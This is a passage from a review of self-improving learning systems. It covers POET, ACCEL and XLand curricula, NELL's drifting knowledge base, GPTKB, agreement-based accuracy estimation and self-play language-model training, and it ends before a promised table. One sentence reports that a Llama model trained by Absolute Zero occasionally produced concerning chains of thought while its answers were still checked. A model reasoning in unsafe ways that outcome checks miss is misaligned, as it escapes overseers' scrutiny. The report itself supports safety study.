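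Parker-Holder and colleagues also recreated six extremely challenging courses from POET's published settings. Their ACCEL walkers rarely succeeded, though nine of the ten solved at least one course at least once in 100 attempts. The comparison is not quite fair to ACCEL, because POET's walker had to cross one fixed landscape while ACCEL's faced a new one each time. Nobody ran POET's walkers on new landscapes, so it is unknown how much of their success depends on the fixed one.

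ACCEL uses far less computation than POET. It needs one graphics processor, and Parker-Holder and colleagues give two estimates of its simulation steps as a share of POET's, under 0.05% and under 0.5%. A rough count fits the higher figure. POET's 20 walkers, each with 512 copies over 25,200 iterations and at most 2,000 steps per attempt, could take about 516 billion steps, not counting transfer. ACCEL took 2.07 billion in a closely related experiment, or 0.4% of that. A drawback is that ACCEL scores courses by one of the regret estimates that Rutherford and colleagues found noisy. But *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) points out that this estimate needs only one agent, while *Enhanced POET*'s novelty measure needs a population.

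Parker-Holder and colleagues expect that POET's specialists may solve courses that a single general walker cannot, at the risk of overfitting to them. The evidence so far seems to support this, but it comes from two sets of experiments with different algorithms, budgets and test courses, not from a direct comparison.

### Telling one agent what to do

A general agent with many possible goals must know which one applies, unlike an agent on an obstacle course, whose goal is always to walk to the right. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) gave the agent its goal as an input. Their DeepMind system, XLand, generates three-dimensional worlds with ramps, floors and movable objects, and has a language for writing goals from simple conditions. One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or to be near the yellow sphere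 while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. The agent earns one point for each moment its goal is met. A task also includes the other players in the world.

Training on a fixed mix of tasks didn't work, so Stooke and colleagues kept changing the mix as the agents improved. They trained several generations of agents, and each new generation learned partly by imitating the previous one, a method known as distillation. Distillation also moves solutions, but it teaches an existing behaviour to a new network, whereas POET copies the network itself. The final agent scored some reward on every held-out task that people could solve, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. That's a low bar, since the goal only has to be true for a single moment. After 100 million more steps of training, about 30 minutes on their hardware, the agent's score often rose dramatically on new tasks where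 an agent trained from scratch usually failed completely.

AdA, a later agent from the same company, can adapt to a new task without further training. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added hidden rules to XLand, such as one that makes a new object appear when a yellow sphere touches a black cube. The agent has to find the rules by experiment and then use them. It plays the same task several times in a row and keeps its memory between trials, while its network's weights stay fixed.

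AdA's score improved with extra trials on over 80% of 1,000 generated tasks that it hadn't seen. On 30 handwritten tasks, its median score rose with more trials about as steeply as that of human players, although the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA failed on a few tasks that people could do, including one that required using one object to push another, which almost never came up in training. People failed on some other tasks that needed very precise control.

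The AdA team compared three ways of choosing training tasks from a pool. Filtering out tasks that were too easy or too hard worked much better than choosing at random, and a form of Prioritised Level Replay worked better still, particularly when the agent had many trials. Each comparison used one training run, because the team had seen little variation between runs. Agents trained with a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on unseen tasks than those trained with a pool of 200 million, and the gap was wider for larger networks.

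XLand and AdA are good evidence that one network can solve a huge range of tasks, including ones it did not train on, but they are weaker evidence of open-ended growth. AdA generated its pool of tasks before training and its curriculum only selected from that pool, so it never created a task by altering one that the agent had just solved. The failure on the pushing task is consistent with this limit, because an agent gets little practice in situations that a fixed generator rarely produces. POET could have made more courses of a rare kind by altering the first one that a walker completed.

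Experiments like these need more computing power than most researchers have. AdA's main agent, for example, trained for 100 billion steps. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) is a flat grid version of XLand that keeps hidden rules and goals but runs fast enough that its developers trained a baseline agent for one trillion steps.

### Since 2025

Most recent systems train a single learner, as ACCEL and AdA do. The Craftax system of Mitsides and colleagues trains one agent, while Zhao and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* and the evolved mathematics problems of Röpke and colleagues each update one language model on all tasks. A language model receives its task as input, as XLand's agent receives its goal, so there is less reason to keep a separate solver for each problem. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts* instead keeps a population of merged models with different strengths. None of these systems repeats POET's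 controls, so it remains unclear how much of POET's advantage a single learner with an adaptive curriculum could match on the same courses.

Another line of work changes the walker's body as well as its network. Wang and colleagues pointed out that a fixed body limits which obstacles POET's walkers can overcome, for example how wide a gap they can jump. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*, survey over a hundred studies that design bodies and controllers together, and count open-ended methods among the four main approaches. They note that even a small change to a body can make its trained controller useless, so testing a new body usually means training a controller from scratch. Copying walkers between courses takes little compute in POET partly because all of its walkers share the same body.

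## Growing a knowledge base from self-made labels

POET can copy a walker to another course with little risk, because the simulator scores the walker there at once. NELL had no such check on a new belief, so its designers relied on repetition. Many web pages state the same fact in different words, so a program that combines weak clues from many pages should make fewer mistakes than one that uses a single clue.

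### One iteration

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, describe NELL's first version. People supplied 10 to 15 examples of each category and relation, along with five text patterns per category and, for each relation, five pairs for which it doesn't hold. NELL then repeated three steps, about once a day:

1. Four extractors, each with its own kind of evidence, proposed candidates. One candidate was that Thrasher is a magazine, and another was that Dan Fouts played in the NFL. Each came with a probability.
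2. A program called the Knowledge Integrator compared the proposals and promoted some of the candidates to beliefs.
3. The extractors retrained on the enlarged set of beliefs.

| Extractor | Evidence | Example of what it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern learner | Words around a phrase, in 2 billion sentences | "cup of aromatic X" suggests a beverage |
| Page-structure learner | Lists and tables on web pages | Each option in one website's menu is a bird |
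| Word-shape classifier | Spelling, capital letters and parts of speech | A phrase ending in "college" is probably a university |
| Rule learner | NELL's existing beliefs | An athlete who plays for a team plays in that team's league |

The page-structure learner searched the web for a few known members of a category, downloaded 50 pages per search and found the code that surrounded those members on each page. Anything else on the page surrounded by the same code became a candidate. The word-shape classifier handled a category only once that category had at least 100 beliefs, and it judged only candidates that other extractors had proposed.

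The rule learner ran every tenth iteration, and a person spent a few minutes approving or rejecting its rules. Mitchell and colleagues list some rejected rules in slides from October 2010. One, with a confidence of 0.94, put every basketball team in the NBA. It fitted 35 of NELL's examples and contradicted none, presumably because the NBA was the only basketball league NELL had read much about.

### From candidate to belief

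The pattern learner gave each candidate the probability

1 − 0.5ᶜ,

where c is the number of learned patterns in which the candidate appeared. The page-structure learner used the same formula, with c as the number of page templates.

| Supporting patterns, c | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.969 |

The formula assumes that each pattern has an independent 50% chance of being right, and that the candidate is false only if every pattern is wrong. The probability that the candidate is false therefore halves with each additional pattern.

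The Knowledge Integrator promoted a candidate if one extractor gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several extractors proposed it with lower probabilities. The pattern learner needed four patterns to promote a candidate by itself, since three gave a probability of only 0.875. But one pattern and one page template, each giving only 0.5, were enough together. In the first long run, about 57% of promoted beliefs had support from more than one extractor. The integrator also checked each candidate against NELL's other beliefs. In this first version, it never removed a belief after promoting it.

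Real patterns are not independent. NELL's earliest patterns for emotions included "heart filled with", "heart was filled with", "heart is filled with" and "heart was full of". The formula counts these as four independent clues, though they are little more than one. The word "blood" could follow all four, which would give it a 0.94 probability of being an emotion. Only a belief that placed blood in a category incompatible with emotions would then keep it out.

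### Five kinds of coupling constraint

Mitchell, in *Never Ending Language Learning*, shows with a small example how quickly drift can start. A program starts with Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle and Montpelier as cities and learns the patterns "mayor of X" and "live in X". It uses these to find San Francisco and Berlin, but also "denial", because people live in denial. From "denial" it learns the pattern "traits such as X", which it uses to find "anxiety" and "selfishness". The program has no examples of things that aren't cities, so nothing stops it from adding these words.

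Coupling constraints stop some of these errors by making NELL learn many categories and relations at once. Mitchell and colleagues describe five kinds:

- Classifiers for the same category should agree, for example on whether "Pittsburgh" is a city.
- Members of a category also belong to any wider category that contains it, so every beverage is a food.
- Some categories can't share members. No athlete is a city, for example. NELL does let other categories overlap, because "apple" can mean a food or a company.
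- Each relation accepts only certain types. In the relation between a zoo and its city, the first phrase must name a zoo and the second a city.
- Learned rules must hold between beliefs. One rule gives a company the same economic sector as its competitor, with a probability of 0.9.

A constraint is useful to the extent that wrong answers break it. Mutually exclusive categories are particularly useful because they supply the missing counter-examples. For instance, every known emotion is also an example of something that isn't a city. NELL did badly on categories that had no similar but mutually exclusive category. Many of its errors for "machine learning author" were computer scientists in other fields, such as Robert Kraut. Mitchell and colleagues expected that adding a category for human-computer interaction authors would help.

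NELL applied the constraints only locally. Tens of millions of noun phrases give about 10¹⁷ possible statements that relate one phrase to another, too many to store or check, so NELL evaluated only the candidates that its extractors rated highly. When a belief changed, NELL updated only the beliefs directly tied to it by a constraint, so a correction took several iterations to spread.

### Training with and without coupling

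Carlson's group measured the benefit of coupling in an experiment that Mitchell and colleagues summarise in their slides. The experiment used only text patterns and page structure from 200 million web pages, and ran for ten iterations with 44 categories and 27 relations. The table shows precision, the share of extracted statements that were correct.

| | Text patterns alone | Page structure alone | Both, coupled |
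|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 41% | 59% | 90% |
| Relations | 69% | 91% | 95% |

Coupling made a large difference for categories, where most of what the text patterns found without it was wrong. For relations, extraction from page structure was already accurate, and coupling added only four points.

The coupled system had both the constraints and a second source of evidence, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from rules such as "no athlete is a city" and how much came from requiring two extractors to agree. Ten iterations are also few for a system meant to run for years.

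### Sixty-seven days

Carlson and colleagues soon ran a longer test of the complete first version of NELL. In 67 days, it completed 66 iterations and promoted 242,453 beliefs. About 95% of these were category memberships and 5% were relations. To estimate precision, several people judged 100 randomly chosen beliefs from each third of the run.

| Iterations | Beliefs promoted | Estimated precision |
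|---|---|---|
| 1 to 22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23 to 44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45 to 66 | 76,116 | 57% |
| Whole run | 242,453 | 74% |

Each figure covers only the beliefs from that period. An estimate from a sample of 100 can easily be off by several points, but the drop from 90% to 57% is far too large to be chance. An overall precision of 74% means the knowledge base held roughly 64,000 false beliefs, about half of them from the last third of the run. The judges were lenient in accepting facts that had once been true, such as the name of a team's former coach.

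The decline was very uneven. Carlson and colleagues judged 25 beliefs per period for each of 14 categories and relations, and most of the 14 stayed above 90% correct. The table shows two of the steady ones and the three that ended lowest, with the number of beliefs promoted in the first and last periods.

| Category or relation | Precision in the three periods | Promoted in first period | Promoted in last period |
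|---|---|---|---|
| Record label | 100%, 100%, 100% | 1,384 | 748 |
| City | 92%, 80%, 96% | 4,311 | 1,002 |
| Team won trophy | 88%, 72%, 44% | 119 | 174 |
| Product type | 28%, 44%, 20% | 35 | 195 |
| Card game | 40%, 20%, 0% | 584 | 2,472 |

The card games came from casino spam, which led NELL to file strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list" as games. The three least accurate predicates (categories or relations) all grew faster at the end than at the start, and restaurants was the only one of the other eleven that did. This makes sense because a category with a limited number of members should grow more slowly as NELL finds them, while a faulty pattern can collect new phrases without limit. A builder who watched only the number of new beliefs would have picked card games as one of the healthiest categories.

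Carlson and colleagues give two reasons for the falling precision. The easiest facts came first, so later ones needed better extractors to reach the same precision. Mistakes also taught NELL to make further mistakes, as happened with baked goods:

1. NELL correctly believed that cookies are baked goods.
2. Many web pages tell visitors to check that "cookies are enabled in" their browser, so the pattern learner took "X are enabled in" as a sign of baked goods.
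3. That pattern also matched "persistent cookies", the small files that websites leave on a computer, and the pattern learner proposed them.
4. The word-shape classifier had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" are baked goods, so it gave the candidate a high probability.
5. Two extractors now supported the candidate, and the Knowledge Integrator promoted it.

If two extractors are each wrong on 10% of candidates and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1%. Here both errors came from the same true belief about cookies, so the second extractor added almost no protection. The theory behind this kind of training also depends on independence. Mitchell cites a 1998 proof, by Avrim Blum and himself, that two classifiers with different evidence can learn from unlabelled data and one weak starting classifier if the two kinds of evidence are independent once the right answer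 is fixed. Spelling and surrounding words are close to independent in this way for many nouns, but not for a word with two meanings.

### Human corrections

By iteration 100, NELL's emotion category had drifted too. It had 2,636 entries and 490 patterns for finding more. The first entries included "shame", "guilt" and "regret", but the latest included "policy relevance", "split personality" and "full support". One of the newest patterns was "browser with JavaScript X", probably because the word "support" often follows "browser with JavaScript".

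At that point the project's members began to check the knowledge base every ten iterations, spending about five minutes on each category or relation. A full check of all 182 took about 15 hours. Three-quarters needed little or no correction. For the other 45, the checkers deleted everything that NELL had added after a certain iteration and labelled some wrong beliefs as counter-examples. The estimated precision of the whole knowledge base had fallen from 90% to 71% during 2010, and by October it was back at 87%.

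People kept correcting NELL for years, flagging 85,088 beliefs over its first 802 iterations, nearly all of them as wrong. The largest burst came between iterations 100 and 177. Project members made most of the corrections in the first two years, and later most came from website visitors and Twitter followers. People made an average of only 2.4 corrections per month for each category or relation. That is little labour for a knowledge base of this size, but it was still human help, so NELL's later accuracy did not come from self-training alone.

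### The run to 2017

By July 2017, NELL had completed 1,064 iterations and held about 117 million candidate beliefs. About 3% of these, 3.81 million, were high-confidence, meaning that one extractor gave the belief a confidence score of at least 0.9 or that several extractors proposed it independently. By then NELL could also delete beliefs whose confidence had fallen.

Mitchell and colleagues also tested whether NELL had become better at reading, using 31 predicates (18 categories and 13 relations) from its original list. They took the knowledge base from 12 points between iterations 166 and 1,026 and trained NELL's extractors on each version. For each version and predicate, they collected the extractors' 1,000 most confident new predictions, leaving out anything that people had already corrected. They sampled 50 predictions from each list, weighted towards the top, and judged about 11,000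 in all by hand.

They scored the lists by mean average precision, which is higher when correct answers are nearer the top. A list's average precision is calculated by finding the share of answers so far that are correct at each correct answer, then averaging these shares. If the first and third of three answers are correct, the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. If the second and third are correct, it is (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.58. The final score is the mean over all predicates.

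Carnegie Mellon University's *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017), the project's final report to the US Air Force, states that this score rose from 0.30 to 0.55. This substantial rise came while the knowledge base was growing by millions of beliefs, so the steady decline of 2010 did not continue. But at 0.55, many wrong answers still rank high on the lists. Human corrections had also shaped the training data in every version after the first hundred iterations. The researchers used a newer copy of the web for the last two tests, so those scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

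Accuracy still varied greatly between predicates. Precision over the 1,000 most confident predictions was well above 95% for rivers and body parts, but well below 50% for the relation between a country and its capital. Old errors also persisted. NELL had correctly learned that "quarterback" and "first base" are positions in sports teams, but it also treated almost any phrase ending in "layer" as one, including "cloud layer". Some such phrases do name positions, and NELL had no easy way to distinguish them from the rest.

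### When a category runs out

NELL kept searching for country names long after it had found most of them. Mitchell and colleagues write that it had learned no useful new countries in the past year and did not detect this. It also kept searching for planets, though there are only a few, and proposed "counter earth" and "asteroid ida" as new ones.

Once NELL has found all the true members of a category, every further addition must be false, however good the extractors are. Continuing to search therefore adds errors as well as wasting computing time. To avoid this, NELL would have needed to monitor each category and stop searching when new additions were mostly wrong. Its developers had found a way to estimate accuracy from how often its classifiers agreed, but in 2018 NELL did not yet use it to decide what to work on.

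Larger categories don't run out, but each new member is harder to find than the last. The first emotions NELL learned included "gladness" and "loneliness", which web pages mention constantly. Later it was adding "incredible lightness" and "cavilingness", along with phrases that aren't emotions at all. Rare words are harder to promote because a word's score depends on how many different patterns it appears in. A common word soon appears in four and reaches 0.938. A rare word may appear in only one, which gives it 0.5, and it then needs support from another extractor that also has little data on it. Lowering the threshold would let in rare facts, but also far more errors, because many false candidates also appear in only one pattern.

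Mitchell and colleagues regard this growing difficulty as inherent in never-ending learning. They responded in part by developing a second system, micro-NELL, which analyses single sentences in depth and so doesn't depend on repetition. From "Gates, Microsoft's founder, announced yesterday that he will step down next month as CEO", it should extract both that Gates founded Microsoft and that he works there, even if no other page mentions either. It uses NELL's existing beliefs to choose between possible readings of a sentence.

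That example also illustrates a problem NELL never solved. A month later, Gates is no longer CEO, but NELL's beliefs carried no dates. Carnegie Mellon University calls this one of NELL's greatest unsolved problems. The other problem it singles out is that NELL accepted claims that web pages often repeated, without assessing whether the pages were trustworthy. Correcting for drift doesn't help with that, because an extractor can accurately extract a false statement.

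### After 2018

NELL seems to have stopped without an announcement after running for nearly nine years. The latest facts on its home page date from September 2018, and its last Twitter posts from February 2019. The two most recent conversations in its user forum, Google Groups' *NELL*, are from February and March 2019, and both are unanswered questions about a server outage. In August 2018 one of the developers had explained there that almost all of the source code was in a private repository, so outsiders could not easily have restarted the system.

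By then researchers were beginning to draw facts from a different source. A language model has already absorbed a large part of the web during training, so a program can ask the model for facts and never open a web page. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) introduced a method called GPTKB, which builds a whole knowledge base in this way:

1. Start with one entity, such as a person or a place, and ask the model for facts about it. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object.
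2. Ask the model which objects are named entities and not, for example, dates or numbers.
3. Ask for facts about each new entity, and repeat.

The first full run started from the American engineer Vannevar Bush and used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. It produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities in 27 hours, at a cost of $3,500. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the run with GPT-4.1 for $14,000 and again produced about 100 million triples. NELL took more than seven years to collect a similar number of candidates. The comparison favors GPTKB, though, because its model had already been trained on text, at a much higher cost that these figures leave out.

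The researchers stopped the first run after ten rounds of questions, so it was unclear whether it would ever have finished. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested whether runs on smaller topics, including ancient Babylon, would finish. They asked several models about Babylon, starting from King Hammurabi, and stopped any run still going after 96 hours.

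| Model | Runs that finished | Average time | Average number of entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 of 10 | 3 hours | 1,670 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 1 hour | 960 |
| Llama 3.3 70b | 2 of 2 | 1 hour | 737 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 96 hours | 190,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 96 hours | 440,000 |

As with NELL's card games, the fastest growth came from runs that had gone wrong. Giordano and Razniewski found that most of the additional output from the two models with enormous totals was invented or unrelated to Babylon, such as Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. A third model repeated a syllable at the end of a king's name, and each longer version counted as a new entity. GPT-4.1 mini also failed to finish when the questions were in Italian, German or French, because it kept producing slight variations on existing names, such as "the government of Elam" and then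 "the government of Elam in the Babylonian period".

A finished run may not have extracted everything the model knows. Ten identical runs with GPT-4.1 mini gave similar totals, but any two shared only about a third of their combined names. Much of that difference is wording, since 58% of names had a near-equivalent in the other run. Different questions can also bring out different facts, so the method gives a lower bound on what a model knows.

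GPTKB's errors spread differently from NELL's because GPTKB doesn't retrain the model on the triples, so a false triple can't change how the model answers. It can still add a false entity to the list, and the program then prompts the model for facts about that entity and adds whatever it makes up. Early versions also identified entities by name alone, so they mixed facts about Munich the city with facts about Munich the film.

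*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) deals with this problem during the run. When a name comes up, the model sees the triple it came from and descriptions of similar existing entities, then decides whether the name refers to a new entity. The resulting knowledge base is smaller, with 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. People checked 200 randomly chosen triples against evidence from the web and judged 94.5% true, 2% false, and the rest somewhere in between. At that rate, the knowledge base would contain roughly 770,000 false triples, but this estimate is very rough because it is based on only four false triples. The weakest step was merging two names for the same thing, such as New York City and the Big Apple, where 9% of merges were wrong.

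NELL's 74% and GPTKB 2.0's 94.5% come from different samples and standards of judgement, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a language model is a much better starting point than a dozen examples per category. However, GPTKB only extracts what a model already contains. It doesn't learn to read better from one day to the next, as NELL was meant to, and it can't add anything that happened after the model's training. *GPTKB Studio* (November 2026) extends the method to any model and any topic. It doesn't guarantee that the triples are correct, because it is meant to expose a model's false beliefs as well as its true ones, so the triples have to be checked against outside evidence.

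## Keeping self-made answers tied to the truth

A language model can give the same false answer every time, so asking again is a poor way to check it. Mitchell and colleagues conclude from a similar problem in NELL that a learner working alone can observe whether its beliefs are consistent, but not whether they are correct. Suppose one of NELL's rules implies that a company belongs to a certain economic sector, and an extractor then finds the same statement on a web page. The two would match if both were right, but also if both had made the same mistake.

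NELL trained for consistency because it had few other training signals, but its precision still fell during 2010. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask under what conditions a learner that becomes more consistent must also become more correct. They consider the general question open, but it has a partial answer for yes-or-no classifiers.

### When agreement reveals accuracy

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) shows how to calculate the accuracy of several classifiers from how often they agree, without any correct answers. The calculation is exact if at least three classifiers answer the same question, each is right more than half of the time, and their errors are independent. Independence means that when one classifier is wrong about an input, the others are no more likely than usual to be wrong about it.

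Let p and q be the accuracies of two classifiers, and a the share of noun phrases on which they agree. With only two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 2pq.

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives

2a − 1 = 1 − 2p − 2q + 4pq = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The quantity 2p − 1 measures a classifier's edge over guessing, and is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect classifier. The agreement rate of two classifiers therefore gives the product of their edges.

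One pair is not enough to separate the two. An agreement rate of 0.74 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but also two classifiers that are each about 85% accurate. A third classifier gives three equations for three unknowns. Suppose that A and B agree on 74% of noun phrases, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Then

- (edge of A) × (edge of B) = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48
- (edge of A) × (edge of C) = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32
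- (edge of B) × (edge of C) = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third gives the square of A's edge, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so A's edge is 0.8 and its accuracy is 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives edges of 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, so their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7.

The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Three classifiers that always gave the opposite answers would agree exactly as often as the original three. Requiring each classifier to beat chance rules this solution out, but agreement rates can't show whether the classifiers meet that requirement, so somebody has to know it beforehand.

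### What shared errors do to the estimate

Without independence, the agreement rate of two classifiers is

a = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and e₁₂ is the share of noun phrases that both get wrong. If the errors are independent, e₁₂ is e₁ × e₂. If they tend to make the same mistakes, e₁₂ is larger and they agree more often. The table keeps the true accuracies at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and C's errors independent, but lets A and B share more and more of their errors.

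| Phrases that A and B both get wrong | Agreement of A and B | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimate for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 6% | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

The formula overestimates the accuracy of the two classifiers that share mistakes and underestimates the accuracy of the one that makes its own. In the last row, A's estimated accuracy is above 100%, which at least shows that an assumption has failed. Three identical classifiers would hide the failure, because they would always agree and the formula would put their accuracy at 100% however bad they were.

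Classifiers can share errors even if they use different evidence, because some noun phrases are harder than others. Suppose that one noun phrase in ten names a city, and that two classifiers each get 99% of the other phrases right but only half of the cities. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both will be wrong on about 2.5% of all phrases. Each has an overall error rate of 5.9%, so if their errors were independent across all phrases, both would be wrong on only about 0.35%, roughly a seventh as many.

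### The test on fifteen NELL categories

Platanios and colleagues tested the method on 15 of NELL's categories, including birds, diseases, rivers and cities, with about 19,000 to 22,000 labelled noun phrases for each. Four classifiers judged each phrase. One used its spelling, one the adjectives that occur with it, one the verbs, and one the other words and phrases around it. The researchers calculated agreement rates without the labels, then used the labels to find the true error rates.

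The exact formula, applied first to three of the classifiers, gave estimates that were off by 0.028 on average, and some of the implied error rates were impossible or worse than chance. NELL's developers had worked hard to give the classifiers separate evidence, yet two of them were wrong together, on average, about nine times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

The researchers then dropped the assumption of independence and used all four classifiers. These give 11 agreement rates (six for pairs, four for groups of three and one for all four) but have 15 unknown error rates, counting the joint ones, so infinitely many solutions fit. The method picks the solution in which the errors are closest to independent. Its estimates were off by 0.005 on average, and it ranked the four classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. With only 50 noun phrases per category, the estimates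 were off by 0.008 on average.

The solution closest to independence is not guaranteed to be the true one. In a second test, where the classifiers used a brain scan to identify which of two passages of a novel a person was reading, the estimates were off by 0.11 with four classifiers and 0.044 with eight. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) accepts the general agreement equations but calls their use for three independent classifiers flawed and logically inconsistent. It also points out that an agreement rate discards information by reducing all the different ways the classifiers can vote to a single number.

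The NELL result is still strong enough to make the method useful for finding the weakest classifier in a system. Later versions, which Mitchell and colleagues describe, also use links between categories, such as the rule that every city is a location. But they all need several classifiers that use reasonably different evidence. A language model that answers the same question ten times draws on the same training each time, so its answers are likely to share errors.

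### Absolute Zero: running the program

A self-play system can avoid this problem if something other than the model determines the right answer. In *Absolute Zero*, the Python interpreter does this for all three types of task. For example, a program that returns the difference between the largest and smallest numbers in a list gives 5 for the input [4, 9, 6].

| Task type | The solver receives | The solver must supply | How Python checks the answer |
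|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | the program and [4, 9, 6] | the output | compares the answer with 5 |
| Abduction | the program and 5 | an input | runs the program on the answer and compares the result with 5 |
| Induction | some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | the program | runs the answer on inputs that the solver hasn't seen |

For abduction, the interpreter accepts any input that produces the required output, not just the original input, so here [0, 5] is as good an answer as [4, 9, 6]. For induction, the solver sees only half of the examples, so a program that just memorises them will fail on the rest. The solver also gets the description because many programs fit any short list of examples.

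To save computing time, Zhao and colleagues run each program only twice to check that it always gives the same output. A program that returns one result 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will pass this check about 82% of the time, so some programs with no fixed answer can still enter the training pool. Two runs will catch most programs whose output varies widely.

With these checks, a 7-billion-parameter coding model raised its average on coding tests from 56.6 to 61.6 and on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best model of the same size that other groups had trained on problems chosen by people. Larger models gained more, with the overall average rising by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model.

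The interpreter checks the answer but not the reasoning that led to it. When Zhao and colleagues trained a Llama model this way, it occasionally wrote chains of thought that they describe as concerning. They call for more work on safety during training.

### R-Zero: taking a vote

Most mathematics problems in plain English have no program to run. As Huang, Yu and colleagues explain in *R-Zero* (2025), the system that Dineen and colleagues later modified takes the most common of the solver's ten answers as the correct one. It trains on these self-made labels in rounds:

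1. Train the proposer to write questions that split the solver's answers.
2. Have it write 8,000 questions, and label each one by the solver's vote.
3. Keep a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
4. Train the solver on these questions, with a reward for each answer that matches the label.

Step 3 removes questions that are too hard or too easy. It also removes many ambiguous questions, because the solver's answers to those tend to disagree. When Huang and colleagues switched the filter off, the average score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 on mathematics tests and from 31.2 to 26.7 on general knowledge and reasoning tests. But the filter also discards questions on which eight or more answers agree, where the vote is most likely to be right, so the solver trains on questions it is unsure about, where the vote is unreliable.

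Huang and colleagues measured how often the labels were right by comparing them with answers from stronger models, using GPT-4o on 200 questions per round and Gemini on 500. The table shows a 4-billion-parameter model's average scores on mathematics tests.

| Round | Solver's score | Correct labels, judged by GPT-4o | Correct labels, judged by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | | |
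| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | | 42% |

The judging models also make mistakes, so neither column gives the exact share of correct labels. But both columns fall steadily, as did the share of correct labels that Dineen and colleagues measured in their own runs of R-Zero. The questions got harder at the same time. The first-round solver answered 59% of first-round questions correctly but only 47% of third-round questions.

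Wrong labels probably don't fully explain the eventual drop in scores. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when about half of its labels were wrong, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model reached its best score after the first round, when 29% were wrong. Huang and colleagues conclude that no single level of label accuracy triggers the decline. They suspect that a model trained only on its own output also becomes less varied in what it produces and reinforces its own biases. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. Another possible explanation is that wrong labels do more harm to smaller models.

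Using the same model as both proposer and solver made the results worse. The share of correct labels fell from 63% to 33% by the third round, and scores declined after the first round. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Such overconfidence is a mild form of the problem with identical classifiers, which agree because they have the same faults.

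Even so, R-Zero did better than *Absolute Zero* on mathematics in Huang and colleagues' tests, scoring 49.9 to 46.4 with the 4-billion-parameter model and 53.7 to 52.7 with the 8-billion-parameter model. This is probably because R-Zero practises on mathematics, while *Absolute Zero* practises only on code. For a few rounds, roughly correct labels in the subject being tested can help more than reliable labels in another subject.

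### Adding a few human answers

Some methods keep the solver's own labels but add a little human data. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the model starts from a set of mathematics problems, a small part of which people have answered, and labels the rest itself. The share of correct labels rose over three rounds, even though the problems got harder. Unlike R-Zero, the method has no proposer that learns to write questions the solver is unsure about. Yu and colleagues report that it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 37.1 to 40.3 in three rounds and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 45.3 to 50.6, but that further rounds added little or lowered the score.

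*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but adds human-written questions, showing a few to the proposer and mixing some into the solver's training.

A model can also train on human answers after self-play. Huang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on a standard set of labelled mathematics problems, and it reached 49.0. When they ran two rounds of R-Zero first, the same training brought it to 51.3. With three rounds, it reached only 49.6, so the benefit had nearly disappeared.

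### Python programs with and without a gate

None of these comparisons separates the questions that enter training from the rewards for answering them. Pu and colleagues did this with a 4-billion-parameter model that had to predict the output of Python programs, *Absolute Zero*'s deduction task. They varied three things:

- **The gate.** When it is on, a program enters the training pool only if it runs and gives the same output twice. When it is off, any response in the right format enters.
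- **The solver's reward.** A checked reward compares each answer with the interpreter's output. An agreement reward gives each answer the share of the solver's 16 answers that match it, whether or not they are right.
- **The proposer's reward.** It is higher when the solver fails more often. A checked version uses the interpreter's output to decide what counts as failure, and an unchecked version uses the output that the proposer itself claimed.

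The experiments covered seven combinations on Python and the same seven on a small artificial language. The table gives the share of test questions the solver got right at the end.

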